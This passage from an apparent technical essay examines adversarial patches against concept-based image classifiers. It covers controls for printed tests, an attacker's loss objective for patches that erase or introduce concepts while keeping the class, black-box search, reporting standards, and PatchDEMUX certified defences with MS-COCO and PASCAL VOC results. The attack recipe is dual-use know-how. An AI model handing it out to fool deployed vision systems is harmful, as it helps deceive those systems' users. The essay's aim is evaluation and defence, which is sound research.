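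A plain black patch on a wing might itself make the model predict "black wing", so a test should include plain patches in several colours and patches of random noise, and compare the attack with whichever harms the predictions most. To test whether a patch can introduce a concept, a better control is a printed photograph of that concept. Brown and colleagues similarly compared their toaster patch with a picture of a real toaster. If people also see a red crown on the sticker, the model has recognised the picture much as they do.

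### An objective for the patch

An attacker with the model's weights could combine the toaster patch's averaging over views with the class constraint from the query attacks. For a patch p, the attacker maximises the average over photographs and views of

sum of log(cⱼ) over the concepts to introduce

\+ sum of log(1 − cⱼ) over the concepts to erase

− μ × max(0, κ − m)

where the scores cⱼ and the original class's lead m come from the picture with the patch in it, and κ and μ are the safety margin and weight from the query attacks. As in the toaster attack, the logarithms make the attacker work on the views where the patch fails. A printed version would also subtract a penalty for colours that the printer can't reproduce.

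Keeping the class unchanged may be harder with a patch than with small changes to every pixel. Even a plain sticker can change the class, and the attacker has to prevent that at every distance and angle. A patch that erases the concept in 80% of views and keeps the class in 90% could do both in anywhere from 70% to 80% of views, so an evaluation needs to count the views in which the patch does both.

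An attacker without the weights could use the same objective in a random search such as Sparse-RS, provided that the service returns concept scores.

### What a printed test should report

The physical experiments on ordinary classifiers show which omissions make results hard to interpret. A test on concepts should report at least:

- **Joint success.** The share of photographs in which the chosen concept flips and the class stays the same.
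- **Baselines from the same camera positions.** The error rates with no patch and with a plain patch. Without them, ordinary camera errors count as successes.
- **Place and size.** Whether the patch covers the concept, and how much of the picture it fills at each distance.
- **Side effects.** How many other concepts flip.
- **Correct labels for the object itself.** A person should check which concepts are visible in each photograph.
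- **The digital result for the same patch.** The difference shows how much printing and photography cost the attacker.
- **Range of conditions.** The number of objects, prints, distances, angles and lighting conditions, and whether the patch works on a model that the attacker did not use to design it.

In a first test, researchers could photograph printed bird pictures or mounted specimens. This would leave out movement and weather, but they could swap patches without moving anything else.

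### Certificates for many concepts

A defender who wants proof of robustness needs a certificate for each concept. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) shows how to get these for multi-label classifiers by treating each label as a separate yes/no classifier and applying PatchCleanser's double masking to each one. The masked images are the same for all labels, so the extra computing time can be small.

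The certificates bound the worst possible result. Suppose a picture shows four objects and PatchDEMUX certifies three of them, but it can't certify that two other objects are absent. Whatever the patch looks like, the classifier will find at least three of the four objects, a certified recall of 75%. It will report at most two false ones, so in the worst case three of its five answers are right, a certified precision of 60%.

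A refinement uses the fact that a single patch can be in only one place. If a patch in the bottom left corner could hide a dog and a bicycle, and only a patch near the top could hide the people, then at least one of the three will always be detected, even though none of them has a certificate of its own.

Jacob and colleagues tested PatchDEMUX on two collections of everyday scenes, with 36 masks and a patch of up to 2% of the picture. The scores are average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds:

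| Dataset | Labels | No defence, no patch | Defended, no patch | Certified for any patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 80 | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | 20 | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

The defence only slightly reduces performance on clean pictures, but its guarantees are modest. At a certified recall of 75% on MS-COCO, certified precision is only 26.4%, so in the worst case almost three quarters of the reported objects would be false. The refinement for a single patch accounts for about three points of the 44.9%. When the patch fills 32% of the picture, the certified score is close to zero.

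Jacob and colleagues think that small objects are part of the problem, because a mask can cover them completely. This would affect bird concepts even more, since PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks for a 2% patch could hide many beaks. A predictor that used only the beak would lose "curved beak" under such a mask and fail the check, while one that inferred the beak's shape from the species could pass. Double masking therefore favours models that don't rely on the part of the image a concept describes.

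For a concept that fills only a small part of the picture, a local model could offer the more useful guarantee that no patch can erase the concept without touching that part. In theory, PatchDEMUX could replace PatchCleanser with an older defence that uses local features.

Certifying the whole explanation is much harder than certifying one concept. If each of CUB's 112 concepts had a certificate on 95% of pictures and the failures were independent, all of them would hold on

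0.95¹¹² ≈ 0.3%

of pictures. To certify the complete list on half of the pictures, each concept would need 99.4%.

Real concepts are not independent. A bird with a red crown usually doesn't also have a blue one, and a small or blurred bird makes many concepts uncertain together. The share of pictures with no failures could range from 95%, if the failures all fell on the same pictures, to zero, if they were spread out as widely as possible. Raman and colleagues sort the 112 concepts into 28 groups by body part. If the concepts in a group always failed together and the groups were independent, the share would be 0.95²⁸, or about 24%.

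The location argument can limit how many readings a patch can change on the other pictures. Suppose ten concepts have no certificate, but no single position puts more than four of them at risk. Then at least 108 of the 112 readings are safe from any one patch. The user still doesn't know which four might be false, a serious problem for a doctor deciding about one bone spur. In that case, certifying the few concepts that affect treatment would make more sense than trying to certify all 112.
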